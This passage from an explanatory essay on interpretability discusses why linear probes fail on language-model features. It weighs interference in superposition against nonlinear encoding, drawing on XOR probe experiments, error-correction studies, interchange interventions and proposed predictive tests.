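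The limit of d/m on the average R² is stricter. If the 1,000 features are independent and each is present in half of the texts, then the features and the XORs of all their pairs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The average R² of linear probes for all 500,500 therefore can't exceed 4,096/500,500, or 0.8%. Real features are rarer and more correlated, so the exact figure doesn't apply to a language model, but a layer still can't make every such combination easy to read.

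Garg and colleagues' bounds are an argument against the half a million extra pair features only if we claim that later layers can read those features linearly too. Writing the code as a longer sum that includes the pairs adds nothing to the layer, because the original 1,000 features still determine every activation vector.

The redescription also leaves fewer predictions to test. If only a and b add vectors, three combinations determine the fourth, because f₁₁ = f₁₀ + f₀₁ − f₀₀. Once we add a vector for the product ab, any value of f₁₁ will fit. With more features, some predictions remain. Ten features and their 45 pairs need 56 vectors, counting the constant, but the features have 1,024 combinations, so we can measure 56 suitable ones and predict the other 968. If those predictions fail and we add vectors for the 120 triples, 848 predictions remain. Adding vectors for every product would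 leave no predictions to test.

### Linear probes that read arbitrary XORs

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found signs that language models make some of these combinations readable. He took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest.

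The probes detected whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They also detected the XOR of the two with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, though the model has no obvious use for it. Marks got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

If the two features only added fixed vectors, the four groups of statements would be centred on the corners of a parallelogram. With equal groups and little scatter, a linear probe for the XOR could get at most three of the four groups right, or 75% of the statements. Marks also centred the negated and plain statements separately by subtracting each set's average activation. This prevents a linear probe from reading "not", but the XOR remained readable.

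One explanation he considered is that many random nonlinear layers make some XORs readable by chance. To test this, he shuffled the model's weights. The XOR probe no longer beat 75%, although probes could still read "Alice" and "not". He gave most weight to another explanation, that the model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with a combination of "Alice" and "not", and a probe can add up these weak signals. Another possibility is that early layers compute many combinations because later layers might use them.

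One reply to Marks suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Two features might rely on the same attention head, a component that copies information between tokens. If the head has to divide its attention between them, each feature is a little weaker when both are present. The last bracket in the equation above would then be small but not zero.

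Other replies suggest the effect may not be universal. On a different model, one researcher got over 90% accuracy for "Alice" and for the sentiment of Amazon reviews, but no more than 75% for their XOR. Another passed artificial features through ten random layers and found a readable XOR only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Othello-GPT is also an exception. Linear probes couldn't read whether a piece was black, which is an XOR of two features that the model stores linearly.

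These results blur the line between the two explanations. Because

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab,

a linear probe can read the XOR if the last bracket in the equation points at least partly outside the plane of the vectors for a and b. If we list only a and b as features, this is nonlinear encoding, because a's vector depends on b. If we also list the XOR, it is linear storage of three features. The probe's accuracy can't tell us which list is better, because both describe the same four vectors.

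The last bracket can also be small. Marks's statements differ in only a few ways, so a probe can pick up a weak signal that thousands of other features might obscure in ordinary text. In his plots, "not" varied along the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) and "Alice" along the third, while the XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward. His results therefore don't show that a model has room for half a million readable pairs.

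A readable XOR also gives probes a new way to fail. If b is absent from all the training texts, a and the XOR always have the same value, so a probe for a learns to use both directions. When b is present, the XOR has the opposite value to a, so its signal pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. If both signals are equally strong, they cancel out and accuracy falls to 50%. If the XOR's signal is 0.3 times as strong as a's, the margin of a probe based on the difference between class averages falls only from 1.09 to 0.91. In Marks's data, a probe for true statements trained on "Alice" worked well on "Bob", but transfer from plain to negated statements was weaker.

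### Does the model make the same mistake?

A model's later layers can read a feature correctly even when a linear probe gets it wrong, because those layers are nonlinear. In Shi and colleagues' opposed pair, the best linear probe returns −0.4 for "French" on a text with code and no French, while one ReLU neuron in the next layer returns the correct value, 0.

Two neurons can do something similar in a crowded layer. If x is a linear readout that should be 0 or 1, then

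ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

is exactly 0 when x is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when x is above 0.75. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the cross-talk has a standard deviation of 0.16, so about 95% of absent features come out as exactly 0. The model can therefore use a feature for which a linear probe has a very low R². This filter can't correct a text that ranks on the wrong side of others, however, because it never reverses the order of two readouts. To correct those errors, the model would have to combine information about several features.

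A network that computes with superposed features over many layers needs such filtering to keep cross-talk from building up. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* describes a theoretical design by Hänni and colleagues that alternates layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. With d dimensions, it can run circuits about d^(3/2) wide, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 262,000 for d = 4,096. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found that a small trained network had learned a code much like the one in this design, but left open whether error-correction layers appear in deeper networks.

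Error correction should make a model more sensitive to changes along feature directions than to changes along mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. Small rotations had little effect, so they recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted the equation

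xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

Here x and y are the amounts of the two directions in the smallest mixture that passes the threshold, each divided by the amount of that direction needed to pass it alone. If the response exponent p is 2, then after this rescaling the model is no more sensitive to the two directions than to their mixtures. If p is above 2, a mixture has to be larger than either direction alone to have the same effect. A response with p = 2 can't favour more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't protect all the features in superposition.

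| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
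| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The matched-prompt directions also had exponents above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. In Gemma, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0 as the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones.

The effect is consistent but small. The equation implies that an equal mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a single direction to have the same effect. At p = 2.3 the mixture must be 5% larger, compared with 41% in a model with completely separate thresholds. The true value of p may be higher, because the estimated directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

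Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention other possible causes. The model may have learned to be robust for unrelated reasons, or it may push activations back towards a curved surface on which they normally lie, in which case features might not have fixed directions. In preliminary work, a search for directions with high exponents found some that didn't behave like features. The study makes it more plausible that models filter interference, but it tested no probes, so it doesn't show that models correct any particular probe's errors.

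We can test whether a model shares a probe's mistakes by looking at what the model does on the texts the probe gets wrong. If a French probe classifies an English restaurant review as French, but the model continues the review in English, the model probably hasn't mistaken the review for French. This doesn't tell us why the probe failed, because the model could use the language information correctly whether the probe's error came from interference or from a nonlinear encoding.

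### What interventions can show

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. Researchers test the second by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected.

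In an interchange intervention, researchers replace one part of a model's activations with the corresponding part from another input. They usually find the part to replace by rotating the activation space, a linear operation. If swapping in the "French" part from another text changes the output language in reviews, song lyrics and code comments, this is good evidence that the model uses one direction for French in all three. If the swap works only in reviews, researchers may be tempted to look for a nonlinear map that works in all three.

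*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that such a map exists for almost any algorithm we choose. The proof assumes that the network gives the right outputs, that different inputs always have different activations, and that, for every output, each layer has some activations that produce it. A flexible enough map can then identify the exact input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that produce that answer. Because the map can run the algorithm itself, finding one tells us little about whether the network does.

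They also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to read a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and name the recipient. The nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly, even on models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. The nonlinear maps failed when tested on names that weren't in the training data. A nonlinear map is therefore more convincing if it works on new inputs and fails on a network with random weights.

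*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead too, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a model stores a noun's gender on one axis, at −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". A second axis alone determines the verb, with −1 giving "is" and 1 giving "are". "The man" lies at (−2, −1) and "the woman" at (2, −1), so the model says "is" after both. If we replace the man's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the woman's, "the man" moves to (0, 1) and the model says "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although it never does in normal use.

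When a probe fails, a successful intervention along some direction isn't enough to show that the model normally uses that direction for the feature. We should also check that the unaltered model's behaviour depends on the feature in the same way.

Researchers disagree about what the evidence from language models shows. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to use a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. A month earlier, the paper on the nonlinear dilemma had cited "strong evidence" that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Both papers discuss the onion codes in small recurrent networks and the circles for days of the week, but Geiger and colleagues count the circles as multidimensional linear features.

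### Can a failed probe count against linear storage?

Garg et al. and Barin-Pacela et al. argue that linear representation does not guarantee linear readout. Their best argument is that the superposition hypothesis predicts probe failures. In simulations where features were stored linearly, linear probes failed where a sparse decoder given the true feature directions succeeded. Barin-Pacela et al. therefore say that the poor results of sparse autoencoders on new data are "not an indictment of the superposition hypothesis".

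The logic of this argument is right, but the theory doesn't predict every failure. Suppose a probe in a 4,096-dimensional layer gives false alarms on 5% of texts. For random interference to cause that at a threshold of 0.5, the cross-talk needs a standard deviation of 0.30, which requires about 380 active features as strong as the target. If the target's vector is half as long as the others, about 95 are enough. So if there is good evidence that only 20 features of equal strength are active, random interference is the wrong explanation, and the errors must come from a few features with large overlaps or from something else.

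Separating storage from readout also weakens one reason for believing in linear storage. Elhage and colleagues argued that linear representations are useful because a neuron in the next layer can select a feature in a single step. The model loses this benefit if interference prevents such selection. Defenders of linear storage can reply that a neuron with a threshold can still filter out much of the interference, and that nonlinear storage might be more fragile in a crowded layer, because other features could change the target feature's signal as well as the background. Both replies are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

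The opposing view is that an appeal to unspecified interference can excuse any failure. Lee and colleagues make a related complaint about the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says only that models represent some features linearly. A defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying it "wasn't one of the *some* features". The best argument for this view is that a list with one feature per text fits any activations perfectly, so if we may add features after seeing the errors, no result can count against linear storage.

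However, the same objection applies to nonlinear encoding. When a linear probe and an MLP both fail, someone can always say that the code is too intricate for the MLP, and the theorem about nonlinear maps shows that a perfect match means little if the map can take any form. The objection also has no force against a specific proposal. For example, Nanda and colleagues named two linear features in Othello-GPT, "mine" and "yours", and tested them with probes and interventions.

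Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one feature, model, layer and dataset, with a set tolerance, and stating whether the claim is about reading the feature or about the model's use of it. This makes claims much easier to test, but a probe that fails such a test still doesn't show whether the model stores the feature as a fixed vector. To find out why the probe failed, researchers need to derive separate predictions from each explanation.

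### What each explanation should predict in advance

The predictions have to differ between the two explanations, and researchers have to make them before looking at the texts that will test them.

| | Interference | Nonlinear encoding |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the error? | Named features, with directions estimated without using the probe's errors | A named context that changes the target's vector |
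| How strong is the effect? | The size and sign of each feature's overlap with the probe | How much the vector shortens, turns or reverses |
| Where should the error vanish? | On inputs without those features, or after subtracting their contributions | Within one context, for a probe trained there |
| What would refute the claim? | The errors remain without those features | The target adds the same vector in every context |

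In the invented English review of a Paris restaurant, "mentions Paris" adds 0.25 to the French probe's output, "food" adds 0.15 and "accented letters" adds 0.2. The total of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5, so the probe labels the review French. If this explanation is right, replacing "café" with "cafe" throughout should lower the output to 0.4 and correct the error. Moving the restaurant to London instead should lower it to 0.35. The same three features should raise the output for a French text from 1 to 1.6. If the output stays at 0.6 without the accents, the explanation is wrong about accents. Anyone who then adds a fourth feature to the explanation should have to test that feature on new texts.

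Interference from hundreds of small overlaps is harder to specify because nobody can name all the features. Anyone proposing this explanation should instead estimate how many features are active and how strong they are, then predict how the error rate changes with the number of active features. If 380 equally strong features cause false alarms on 5% of texts, the rate should be about 1% on texts with half as many. If the rate is the same for both groups of texts, random interference isn't the main cause.

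As in the earlier example, a claim of nonlinear encoding might be that "French" raises the probe's output by 1 in prose but only 0.3 in song lyrics. This would explain why the probe misses French lyrics. It also predicts that matched pairs of new songs will show a shift of about 0.3 and that a probe trained only on lyrics will work on lyrics. If the shift is 1 in both contexts, the claim is wrong.

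A defender of linear storage could account for the same numbers with a separate "French song" feature that lowers the output by 0.7. To distinguish the two explanations, the defender has to say what else this feature does. For example, adding its vector to the activations for a prose text might change the model's predictions in a particular way. If neither side can name an observation on which they disagree, they are describing the same code in different words.

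Graded features offer a clearer test, because a curve can be used to predict activations for values we haven't measured. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average activations for line lengths from 1 to 150 characters lie on a curve. We could fit a smooth curve to the averages for odd lengths and use it to predict those for even lengths. Accurate predictions would favour the curve over 150 separate features with unrelated vectors, which would give us no basis for predicting the even lengths. The linear explanation would then also need a reason why the 150 vectors are arranged so regularly.
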